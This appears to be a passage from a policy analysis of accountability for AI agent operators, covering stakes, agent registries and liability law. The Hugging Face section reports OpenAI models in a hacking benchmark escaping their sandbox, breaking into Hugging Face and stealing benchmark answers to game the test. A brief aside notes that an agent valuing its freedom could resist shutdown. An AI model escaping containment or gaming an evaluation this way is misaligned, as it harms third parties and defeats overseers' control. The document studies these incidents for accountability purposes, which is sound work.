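Some of AgentCity's other rules slash a stake without a decision by the panel. Before each task, for example, the market's infrastructure computes a fingerprint of the agent's program and compares it with the registered one. If no answer arrives within two seconds, the delay counts as a mismatch. The penalty for a mismatch is 500 units, more than the entire 150-unit stake for a low-risk task. Read literally, these rules mean that an operator could lose the whole stake because of a slow server it does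 not control. The operator could ask for compensation from the insurance pool, but a member of the panel would decide whether to grant it.

Slashing honest operators by mistake can be expensive when stakes are large, even if it is rare. Slashing a third of a $376,259 stake costs the operator about $124,000. If this happened to an honest operator once in a thousand tasks, it would add $124 to the average cost per task. Borrowing the stake for a day at 10% a year costs about $103. Honest operators have to recover both costs from their customers, and those who cannot will leave.

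Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the difference between what honest and dishonest operators can expect. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, makes this precise for networks that pay independent providers for storage, wireless coverage or computing. In every period an audit passes or fails each provider. A provider who fails loses some or all of their stake and goes on probation at lower pay. Honest work is the better choice if

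amount slashed + value of lost future pay ≥ gain from cheating / (failure rate of cheats − failure rate of honest providers)

Qazi defines the deterrence ratio as the largest value of the right-hand side across all the ways and circumstances in which a provider might cheat. For the operator who could gain $500, if audits fail 80% of cheats and no honest providers, the penalty has to be at least 500 / 0.8 = $625. If audits also fail 10% of honest providers, the penalty has to be at least 500 / (0.8 − 0.1), or about $714. With half the stake at risk, the minimum stake rises from $1,250 to about $1,430. Qazi proves that no combination of stakes and rewards based on pass-or-fail audits can prevent a profitable form of cheating that fails audits no more often than honest work does.

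Checking less often also raises the penalty needed. If the network audits one period in ten, chosen at random, the penalty has to be ten times as large.

Under the formula, reputation can also replace part of a stake. The operator with the well-rated agent would lose about $461 in future pay after one very bad result. If that loss is real and the operator is patient, slashing has to supply only the remaining $164 of the $625 penalty, so a stake of about $330 would be enough. In Qazi's own example, the largest permitted stake supplies half of the required penalty, and lower pay during probation supplies the other half.

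### Penalties that nobody has to choose

A marketplace might threaten to expel any seller who cheats, then relent when the cheater is its most profitable seller. Sellers who expect this will not take the threat seriously. In traditional models of repeated dealings, a punishment deters only if the punisher would find it worthwhile to carry out. Qazi notes that a smart contract removes this problem because it slashes the stake whenever the recorded outcome is a failure, regardless of the cost to the marketplace.

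The advantage depends on where the recorded outcome comes from. Qazi assumes that auditors report truthfully and relies on a separate mechanism to motivate them. In AgentCity, people can release a frozen agent, reclassify a freeze as a mistake or change the size of the stakes, so they can spare an important operator before the contract takes any money. This discretion is also the main protection against wrongful slashing, so a market that removes it makes honest operators bear more of the software's errors.

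Two networks Qazi discusses suggest that automatic penalties are not enough when evidence is weak. Filecoin, a storage network, slashes a provider's collateral when the provider fails to prove that it still holds a customer's data. Helium, a wireless network, relies on nearby hotspots to confirm one another's coverage. According to Qazi, both have suffered substantial attacks in which providers faked their locations or traded with themselves.

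AI work is among the hardest to audit. A provider can run a cheaper model than the customer paid for, and an auditor who sees only samples of the output may not be able to tell. As the cheaper model's output gets closer to that of the promised one, the gap between how often cheating and honest providers fail audits approaches zero, and the required penalty grows without limit. Qazi concludes that networks for AI work should work on verifying the computation first, because providers often won't be able to afford the necessary stakes.

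### Where stakes fall short

The operator can lose no more than the stake, however much harm the agent does. The formulas compare the penalty with the operator's profit, which can be much smaller than the harm. The operator of MJ Rathbun gained no money from the attack on Shambaugh, so even a one-dollar stake would have satisfied AgentCity's condition. A careless operator's incentive depends instead on how much supervision reduces the expected penalty. If supervision lowers the chance of an incident from 10% to 2%, the $1,250 stake makes supervision worth only about $40 to the operator.

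The deposit must also still be held when the misconduct is discovered. AgentCity returns a task stake once the work passes its checks, and an agent can reclaim its registration stake as soon as it has no active project. If a customer discovers fraud a week later, the operator may already have both deposits back. Qazi's model keeps a stake locked for a set time after the operator asks for it back. A longer lock leaves more time for complaints but costs honest operators more.

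Stakes deter only the people whose money is at risk. A hacker who takes over someone else's agent can ignore the stake, although its owner has a reason to improve security. Pooled stakes create the same problem among operators. AgentCity lets several operators combine their money to meet a large stake requirement, and they share any slashing in proportion to their contributions. Suppose ten operators contribute equally to the $376,259 stake and one of them steals $100,000. If the market detects the theft, the pool loses about $124,000, but the thief's share of that loss is only about $12,400. The other nine would have to screen and monitor their partners, and customers can't tell whether they do, because the pool has no reputation score.

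Ruan and Zhang introduced pooling because large stakes shut out operators with little money. They concede that high-risk work could end up with a few well-funded companies. A daily financing cost of $103 may be affordable for a business that can borrow $376,000, but most individuals cannot borrow that much at a reasonable rate.

A fairer reply is to let operators take on more work as their stake grows. With 80% detection and half the stake at risk, a $250 deposit is enough to deter a theft of up to $100. The marketplace could limit a new operator to jobs that expose customers to no more than that, then raise the limit as the operator adds earnings to the deposit. AgentCity also requires smaller stakes for tasks that put less of a project at risk. If an attacker could take only 7.5% of a $100,000 project through a task, the stake is $28,219. The limit has to cover all of an operator's open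 jobs together. Otherwise, an operator could use a single $250 deposit for five $100 jobs at once and steal $500 for an expected loss of $100. AgentCity avoids this by locking a separate stake for each task. Even with work limits, a poor operator who is qualified for a large job still needs a large stake or a partner.

The value of a stake can also change after the operator deposits it. Based on Ruan and Zhang's figures, the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, is about $2,500, so the $376,259 stake is about 150 ether. If the price halved during the project, the stake would be worth about $188,000 and would deter thefts of only up to $50,000, while the project would still be worth $100,000. Qazi's analysis does not specify the stake's currency. The marketplace's own token would be especially risky, because news of a large fraud could lower its price just when other operators are deciding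 whether to stay honest.

A marketplace can avoid most of this risk by holding stakes in the currency in which customers count their losses, or in a token designed to track it. It could also require operators to add money when the price of the staked asset falls, as a broker does with a customer who trades on credit. But honest operators would then all have to add money at the same time, and some would have to stop working. The marketplace could instead lower each operator's work limit as the price falls. Operators wouldn't have to add money, but they would do less business until the price recovered.

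## What have open agent registries shown in practice?

An open registry accepts any agent without checking who runs it. Several research teams have studied one, ERC-8004, since it went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *AgentValve* cites a count of more than 550,000 registered identities by October. ERC-8004's identity and reputation registries now run on more than twenty blockchains.

### Owning an agent means holding a token

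Registering an agent creates a token of the kind used for digital collectibles. The token's number identifies the agent, and whoever controls the wallet that holds the token owns the agent. The token can point to an optional registration file, which describes the agent and lists web addresses where other software can reach it.

Owners can transfer these tokens, and the feedback stays attached to the token number. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, warns that someone can therefore sell an old identity with a clean history, along with its reputation. *ERC-8004*, as De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) drafted it, already let an owner change an agent's address, but tokens were only a possible future direction. The market for these tokens may grow because, under Ethereum's related draft standard ERC-8217, whoever holds a collectible also controls the agent registration bound to it. A developer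 in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread reports that the marketplace OpenSea supports this for its collections.

An operator who cheats can buy an identity with a good reputation and skip the newcomer stage that makes it hard to start over. Coming back then costs whatever a used identity sells for. One benefit of these sales is that an operator who plans to quit has a reason to keep the identity's record clean until someone buys it.

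It is unclear how often agents are sold. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, recorded 1,961 transfers involving 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents, but a transfer may not be a sale. One platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents on the blockchain Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes non-transferable tokens. An owner could still sell the wallet's private key, but the buyer would have to trust the seller not to keep a copy.

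The reputation registry lets any address rate an agent, except addresses belonging to the agent's owner or to anyone the owner has authorised to manage it. A rating is a number with optional labels, such as "quality" or "uptime". The registry calculates no official score, so readers have to decide whose ratings to count. An earlier version of Ethereum's text required the agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. The deployed version dropped this requirement, which makes it easier both to complain about an agent and to write fake reviews.

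The third registry, for independent checks of an agent's work, would introduce stakes. Singh reports that its developers withdrew it for rework, and it was not part of the official deployment in September 2026. ERC-8004 as deployed can therefore lower an operator's score but can't take the operator's money. Even in the planned version, the stake belongs to the checkers, who would lose it for false reports under rules set by each checking service.

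### Who has registered?

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses every event in the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026. The data cover 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. The researchers also downloaded the registration files and matched the records with transaction fees and payments.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
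|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
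| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no registration file, and nearly half of all agents came from 446 bulk transactions. The services that the study's abstract calls live were counted from what the files declare, so the share of agents that would answer a request could be even lower. Only 0.9% of agents had both a fairly complete registration and an owner who did anything with it after setting it up. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) likewise found many registrations on Ethereum but little sign of working agents.

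Reserving a name for later use is not misconduct, but it makes the number of registrations a poor measure of how many operators a registry could discipline. The number of wallets is not much better, because a wallet with thousands of agents may belong to a platform that registers them for its users, as Nookplot does. More than half of the agents on BNB Smart Chain share one description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", although ownership there looks evenly spread. These agents could belong to many customers of one product or to one operator with many wallets, and the registry doesn't show which.

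### One rating can make or break a score

Xiong and colleagues tested whether an agent's average rating could serve as a trust signal. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, so a single extreme value can move the average as far as the reviewer likes. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

(n + 1) × τ − n × m

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

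Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 would block this attack but still allow a slower one. Raising the average of n ratings from m to τ would then take about n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ) perfect ratings. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost less than three cents on Base. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent on each blockchain needs only one perfect rating.

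The standard warns that averages over all reviewers are open to Sybil attacks and tells readers to choose reviewers they trust. But Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate reviewers did not yet exist. Choosing ratings by label doesn't help much either, because reviewers use the same label in different ways. Under "review", some rate out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 ratings were amounts of revenue.

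Few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer used the agent. Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings included neither a payment receipt nor a link to a task. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that the x402 protocol uses. Also on Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file, so customers could not use the registry to find out what those agents did or how to reach them.

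Singh recommends counting only reviews that come with a payment receipt. In these data, that filter would have made no difference on Base, where flagged reviewers left 92.6% of the ratings with a declared receipt and the same share of those with no evidence. The registry does not verify receipts, and even a genuine receipt may only show an operator paying their own agent.

For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the scores on one blockchain were unrelated to those on the other. If both sets of scores measured how well an agent works, they should have agreed at least roughly. Because the blockchains don't share a record, an operator with a bad score on one can also easily start again on another.

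### How the study identified Sybil reviewers

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees, and the first person to send it some is often its owner. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same source, including a source that had funded one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base.

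This method can flag innocent people. Two strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but they describe no similar exception for exchanges, which often pay out from ordinary wallets. New users who each receive a little starting currency from the same company would also look like one person.

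The rule can also miss real Sybils. An operator who funds each wallet from a different source leaves no common trail, and the rule ignores smart contracts. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 then made no further transactions. The rule would not link these wallets through the contract, but Xiong and colleagues found them by looking at transaction patterns.

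The shares in the table are therefore rough estimates, but some of the groups behind them are hard to explain as independent reviewers. On BNB Smart Chain, twenty wallets with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. This group wrote about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, so the scores there would be unreliable even if every other flagged reviewer were honest. The evidence is weaker for Ethereum, where most rated agents still had ratings after the researchers removed those from flagged reviewers.

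Reviewers who share an owner may not intend to deceive. Liu found that a single address had written 65.8% of the ratings for the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, but cautions that this does not establish malice. A service that automatically checks whether agents are online would leave a similar pattern. Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged reviewers raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

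There was also little to steal. Base agents whose payments the researchers could trace had received a median of 70 cents, which is 259 times the cost of manipulating a score but hardly worth the effort of fraud. The low cost of manipulation will matter more if agents start to handle larger sums.

### Would verified operators have fixed it?

These findings are what theory predicts for a system where names and reviews are free. They show that a public record of feedback is not enough to create a reputation worth protecting. We can't infer from them how a registry with verified operators would perform, because ERC-8004 didn't verify operators and the study had no verified group for comparison.

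Identity verification would probably help with some of these problems. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting how much each principal, rather than each address, can influence a score. They suggest grouping reviewers by funding source or verified identity and preventing owners from rating their own agents through other wallets. If each person had one identity, the twenty wallets on BNB Smart Chain might have counted as a single reviewer.

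Even with verified identities, some reviewers could still score out of 5 and others out of 100, and an operator whose agent has no customers would still have no reputation. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that 95% of the 34,338 agents on Ethereum by 9 June had no reviewers.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) concludes from such results that an agent's identity should link its operator, software version, wallet permissions and past behavior. This would connect the wallet to a person, but no one has measured the proposal's effect. Xiong and colleagues also did not study whether manipulated scores cost anyone money or whether bad ratings led operators to change their agents.

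### Moltbook's 88 agents per owner

Moltbook asked users to claim their agents through an X account, which linked the agents to people only weakly. In early 2026 the security company Wiz got into the site's database within minutes, using a key left visible in the site's web pages. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site advertised 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't limit how many agents a person could register, so a short program could have created millions.

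Even when one person owned many agents, a moderator with a list of owners could in principle have held that person accountable by banning all of the agents together. But the banned owner could have opened another X account.

The larger problem was that nobody could be sure who had written a post. Wiz found that people could publish posts that appeared to come from agents, and Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz researcher Gal Nagli as saying that the site could not tell an AI from "a human with a script". The database also exposed the access keys of all 1.5 million agents, and anyone on the internet could change its contents. An outsider could have used an agent's key to post in its name, and anyone tracing the post would have reached the agent's owner instead of the outsider. Wiz's count of owners may also be wrong, since it comes from records that anyone could have edited.

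### AgentValve limits what a stranger can steal

AgentValve, a payment protocol from October 2026, works without identifying the operator. It limits how much money honest buyers can lose to dishonest sellers, however many identities the sellers create. It builds on the idea of trust as a flow through pipes, but sets a monetary limit on each pipe.

Suppose a buyer trusts a data company up to $30, and the data company trusts a seller up to $20. The buyer can then pay the seller up to $20 through the data company. Even if the seller creates 10,000 fake customers who all trust one another up to a million dollars, money from honest buyers still has to pass through the $20 link. If honest participants have two such links to a group of cheats, the group can take at most $40 at any one time.

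A payment goes through three steps:

1. Software outside the blockchain finds one or more routes of trusted links from buyer to seller.
2. A smart contract checks that the links have enough room, pays the seller and reserves that amount on every link. Other payments cannot use the reserved room.
3. The buyer reports on the result. A good report frees the reserved room and adds a direct link from buyer to seller for the amount paid. A neutral report only frees the room. A bad report removes it permanently. If the buyer doesn't report in time, the contract treats the result as neutral.

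AgentValve's first links come from TrustRoots, a set of participants chosen at the start and assumed to be honest. This is a substantial assumption, since someone has to choose them. A new seller can get a link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's limit, so stealing $100 through a new $100 link earns nothing.

A seller can steal more after earning new links. For example, a seller who does honest $50 jobs for ten buyers gains $500 of new links and could then steal that amount. The limit also applies only to a single moment. If buyers discover a fraud after the reporting deadline, the links are free again and the seller can repeat the fraud. A longer deadline would help, but it would tie up honest participants' links for longer.

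Dishonest buyers can do damage too, because a false complaint removes room from links between honest participants. AgentValve limits this damage by capping route length. With at most six links in a route, each dollar that attackers have paid to honest sellers can destroy at most five dollars of trust between honest participants. A buyer can also temporarily block links by paying and then not reporting, a problem the designers leave for future work.

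The tests used a prototype on a private copy of an Ethereum-style blockchain, so no real money was at risk. The researchers built a trust network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and added up to 10,000 fake identities. With AgentValve, the amount that honest buyers could lose stayed the same, but it grew 10,000-fold under two simple rules that set spending limits by an agent's total feedback. The comparison is lopsided because those rules had no defence against fake reviews. The AgentValve result also follows from a mathematical proof, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

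AgentValve would have blocked many honest payments on the network built from Ethereum data. In a sample of 100, it allowed 41 when each payment could use up to four routes of at most six links each. Another 44 could not have gone through by any route, because the links were too few or too small. In an artificial network with 8,192 agents and many more links, AgentValve allowed 85% of payments under the same limits and all of them when payments could use more and longer routes. The design therefore works best in a mature market, but buyers most need protection from strangers in a new market, where agents know few others.

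Fees are another obstacle. The simplest payment, over a single link, costs 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum. The x402 payments that Ramji and colleagues studied averaged about 9 cents, so the fee could exceed the purchase. Transactions on Base are far cheaper, which might make small payments practical there.

AgentValve does little to penalise an operator. A bad report reduces what the seller can earn in future, but the seller keeps the payment and the victim gets nothing back. The report also uses up trust between the intermediaries on the route, who may have done nothing wrong.

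### Has any operator lost a stake or their standing?

Neither these studies of ERC-8004 nor Wiz's and Fortune's accounts of Moltbook document an operator who lost a stake or their standing because of what an agent did. No lost stakes are documented because ERC-8004 holds no deposits from operators and AgentValve has been tested only as a prototype. Filecoin's slashing penalizes storage providers, not operators of AI agents.

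Loss of standing is harder to rule out, because an operator whose agent got bad ratings may have lost customers without the registry recording it. OB-David and other participants in that discussion point out that most of what agents do for one another happens outside the blockchain. The clearest loss of standing over AI-generated falsehoods is still that of Ars Technica.

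## What can courts add, and what if the operator cannot pay?

A court can take money from an operator who never posted a stake and award it to a victim who never dealt with the agent. It can also order the operator to run its agents differently. But the plaintiff must first show a legal basis for holding the operator liable for what the agent did.

### How an agent's act becomes the operator's liability

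The usual reason is negligence, which depends on the operator's conduct and not the agent's. According to an analysis of AB 316 for the California Legislature, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury and damages. Developers or users of AI would be liable if their oversight or deployment of the system fell below a reasonable standard. Letting an agent publish posts that nobody has read, as MJ Rathbun's operator seems to have done, might fall below that standard. An operator who read every draft but missed one false sentence might have been careful enough, in which case the victim would recover nothing.

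Vicarious liability fills this gap for human employees. An employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer supervised them well. This gives employers a reason to take precautions that no court could check afterwards. But vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone else, and an AI agent cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. Courts could extend the rule by asking whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful in a human employee. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis argued for treating some corporate algorithms as employees.

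Agency law mostly concerns transactions. A principal is bound by a deal if the agent had authority to make it, or the principal led the other side to believe so. In American law the agent must also consent to the relationship, which software cannot do. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of that law, therefore treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody expected. Someone who hired a human can sometimes escape a deal because the agent had no authority to make it. An operator cannot use that defense for a tool, and so can be worse off.

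The rules on electronic contracts support the same conclusion. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed it. The federal E-Sign Act adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person bound by the contract.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that sells a product for half its value. The seller is probably bound by the sale, though a court may cancel it if the buyer knew that the price was a mistake. That is harder to establish if the buyer is also a program. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, let a customer's trading software sell at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the contracts in 2020. It looked at what the customer's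 programmer knew, because the program itself knew nothing. That test suits software with fixed rules, but the people who build a language-model agent may have no beliefs about the deals it will make.

Some operators pay for their agents' mistakes without a lawsuit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* mentions a company that used AI for much of its sales and customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, the chief executive honoured them.

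### Where the comparison with a human agent breaks down

Comparing AI agents with human agents is most useful for predicting what will go wrong. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. People who hire brokers or managers face the same problems, which agency law has rules to address.

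Those rules rely on enforcement, and the comparison fails there because an AI agent has no income, freedom or reputation to lose. An operator can still shut the agent down, but Kolt points out that this may be expensive if a business depends on it. Developers could try to build an agent that cares about penalties, but an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its operator, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being turned off.

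Closer supervision has limits too. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, whom Kolt quotes, see a basic contradiction in asking humans to monitor systems meant to outperform them. Kolt also objects to agents that are loyal only to their users, because such agents may harm others. Making operators liable partly addresses this problem by giving them a reason to care about harm to outsiders.

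In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for engineering solutions, rather than applying the law directly to software. An AI agent usually orders goods or sends money through another company's software interface (API), which can refuse a request that exceeds the operator's limits. Someone who hires a human agent may have to sue after the agent exceeds their authority. Desai and Riedl also find that computer science has no counterpart to an agent's duty of loyalty, and they want developers to include one when they train models.

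Limits like these could also matter in court, because an operator who set none will find it harder to prove reasonable care. But they work only as long as the agent cannot get around them, and in July 2026 agents at OpenAI got around theirs.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. It had turned off the classifiers that normally keep its models from high-risk cyber activity. The test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could only install software packages through an intermediary server. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and moved through the research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, broke into its production database and took them.

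*Security incident disclosure* (2026), by the victim, Hugging Face, describes how a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's servers. The attacker then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found unauthorised access to some internal datasets but no tampering with its public models. It rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists and informed the police. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR later found that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days.

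Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but when it published its account on 16 July it did not know which model had carried them out. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity on its own side, and on 21 July the company announced that its models were responsible. Even with a good record of what the agents did, the public learned who the operator was only because OpenAI came forward.

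OpenAI said it had tightened its controls and accepted slower research as a result, and it deactivated an unreleased model involved in the attack. It also helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyber defence, but its list of remedies included no payment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for $100 million of computing and a full record of the agents' actions. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, as Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). Delangue was not suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

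### The lawsuits that followed

Others did take legal action. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General announced that 15 states had jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. On 29 September, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It seeks no damages, only a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. The suit appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

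LASST relies on AB 316 and on California's anti-hacking statute, which covers people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission. The knowledge requirement could be a serious obstacle, because OpenAI says it found out only afterwards that its models had broken into Hugging Face. AB 316 stops a company from blaming the AI's autonomy, but it does not establish that the company knew what the AI was doing. LASST would have to persuade the court to treat the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's, or to find that OpenAI knew enough when it set up the test.

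California's attorney general sued on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, and that OpenAI misled the public about safety. The state also alleges that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office of more than 80 losses of control during testing, Smalley reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

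The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, restore money that others lost and pay $2,500 per violation. The statute does not define a violation, so the total depends on how the court counts. Counting 80 losses of control would give $200,000, counting the 700 agents would give $1.75 million, and counting the 17,000 logged actions would give $42.5 million. All three totals are less than the value of the computing that Delangue requested. The total could be much higher if the court counts users who saw misleading safety promises. The state also seeks the surrender of profits, which could be much higher too, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

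Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, argues that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. That is true, and the case is also easier than most because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and wanted the test results, so no court has to divide the blame among a developer, a host and a user. Both suits show that plaintiffs can identify a well-known company, but they are at an early stage, and it is not yet known what the company will have to pay.

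### What AB 316 and the European directive change

AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, but under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, they may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The foreseeability argument can overlap with the barred one, because a company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. This argument is more convincing the more surprising the agent's behaviour was.

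The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, mainly targets manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers must pay for harm caused by defects even if they were not careless. If a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by later updates under their control.

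An operator is not liable under the directive just for running an agent, although someone who substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Hugging Face could not have claimed because it is a company, and Shambaugh could not have claimed for a damaged reputation. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, and this exemption may cover OpenClaw. The European Commission proposed a companion law to help people sue over careless uses of AI but withdrew it in 2025.

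Neither law requires anyone to register an agent. In the United States, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy unveiled the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to Lopez, the bill would make the companies behind AI agents liable when those agents hack into other people's systems. It would not help victims of defamation, and it has no effect unless Congress passes it.

### The judgment-proof problem

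OpenAI could pay a large judgment, but many operators could not. The economist Steven Shavell analysed what this does to incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, published in 1986. People are judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, h the harm and y the operator's assets. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises

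x + p(x) · h

An operator who must pay for any accident, but who owns less than h, minimises

x + p(x) · y

An operator with $10,000 who might cause a loss of $1,000,000 therefore takes care as if the loss were $10,000. The table illustrates this with invented figures for three levels of supervision. The cost of supervision is the value of the operator's time, so it does not reduce what a court could seize.

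| Supervision | Cost | Chance of an accident | Expected total for an operator who can pay $1,000,000 | Expected total for an operator with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $20,000 | $200 |
| Spot checks | $50 | 1% | $10,050 | $150 |
| Review of every action | $2,000 | 0.2% | $4,000 | $2,020 |

The wealthy operator reviews every action because that is the cheapest option overall. The poor operator only spot-checks them, so an accident is five times as likely. Victims' expected loss is $10,000, of which they can expect to recover $100. The poor operator will also run the agent for any benefit above $150, although society would be better off without an agent that brings in so little.

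Operators may take proper care even if they cannot pay for the whole loss. In this example, an operator with more than $243,750 would review every action. The figure falls to $195,000 under a negligence rule that requires full review, because an operator who meets the standard owes nothing if an accident still happens. Shavell likewise found that negligence rules give people with limited assets more reason to take care. But neither rule would give an operator with $10,000 enough reason to review every action.

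Weak attribution makes the problem worse. If victims can identify the operator only half the time, the $10,000 at risk shrinks to an expected $5,000. Spot checks and no supervision then each cost the operator $100. If the chance of identification falls any lower, the operator has no reason to supervise the agent.

Courts can still threaten people who have no money. Someone who defies a court order can go to jail, and prosecutors can charge an operator who uses an agent for fraud. But carrying out these threats usually requires proof that the operator knew what was happening or disobeyed an order, so they do less to deter ordinary carelessness.

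### Becoming poor on purpose

A wealthy operator can arrange to be judgment-proof. Someone with $10 million could create a separate company for each agent and put $10,000 into each one. Under limited liability, a company's owners normally lose only what they have invested in it. If one agent caused a loss of $1,000,000, its company would go bankrupt and the owner would keep the other $9,990,000. Judges can make owners pay if the owners have abused the company form, but they are reluctant to do so, and putting too little money into the company is often not enough reason.

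Limited liability does not protect people from claims about their own conduct. An owner who carelessly sets up an agent can be personally liable, even if a company formally runs it. In a separate suit over the harms of ChatGPT, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs similarly asks the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for conduct it calls reckless and wilful. To win such a claim, the plaintiff must prove what a particular person did wrong, which is difficult when an agent makes most of the decisions.

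### Ways to put money behind an agent

Several proposals would ensure that there is money to pay victims. They differ in who finally bears the loss.

| Arrangement | Who pays the victim | Who finally loses money | Does limited liability weaken the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The operator, through premiums and any deductible | Little, if the premium reflects the operator's care |
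| Surety bond | The bond company, up to the bond's value | The operator, who must repay the bond company | Little, if the owners guarantee repayment |
| Tiered registration | Whoever provides the cover required for that tier | The same party as under that cover | It depends on the cover |
| Peculium | A fund set aside for the agent | The operator, up to the size of the fund | Yes, by design |
| A-corp | The company | Its owners, up to their investment | Yes, unless the company must also carry insurance |

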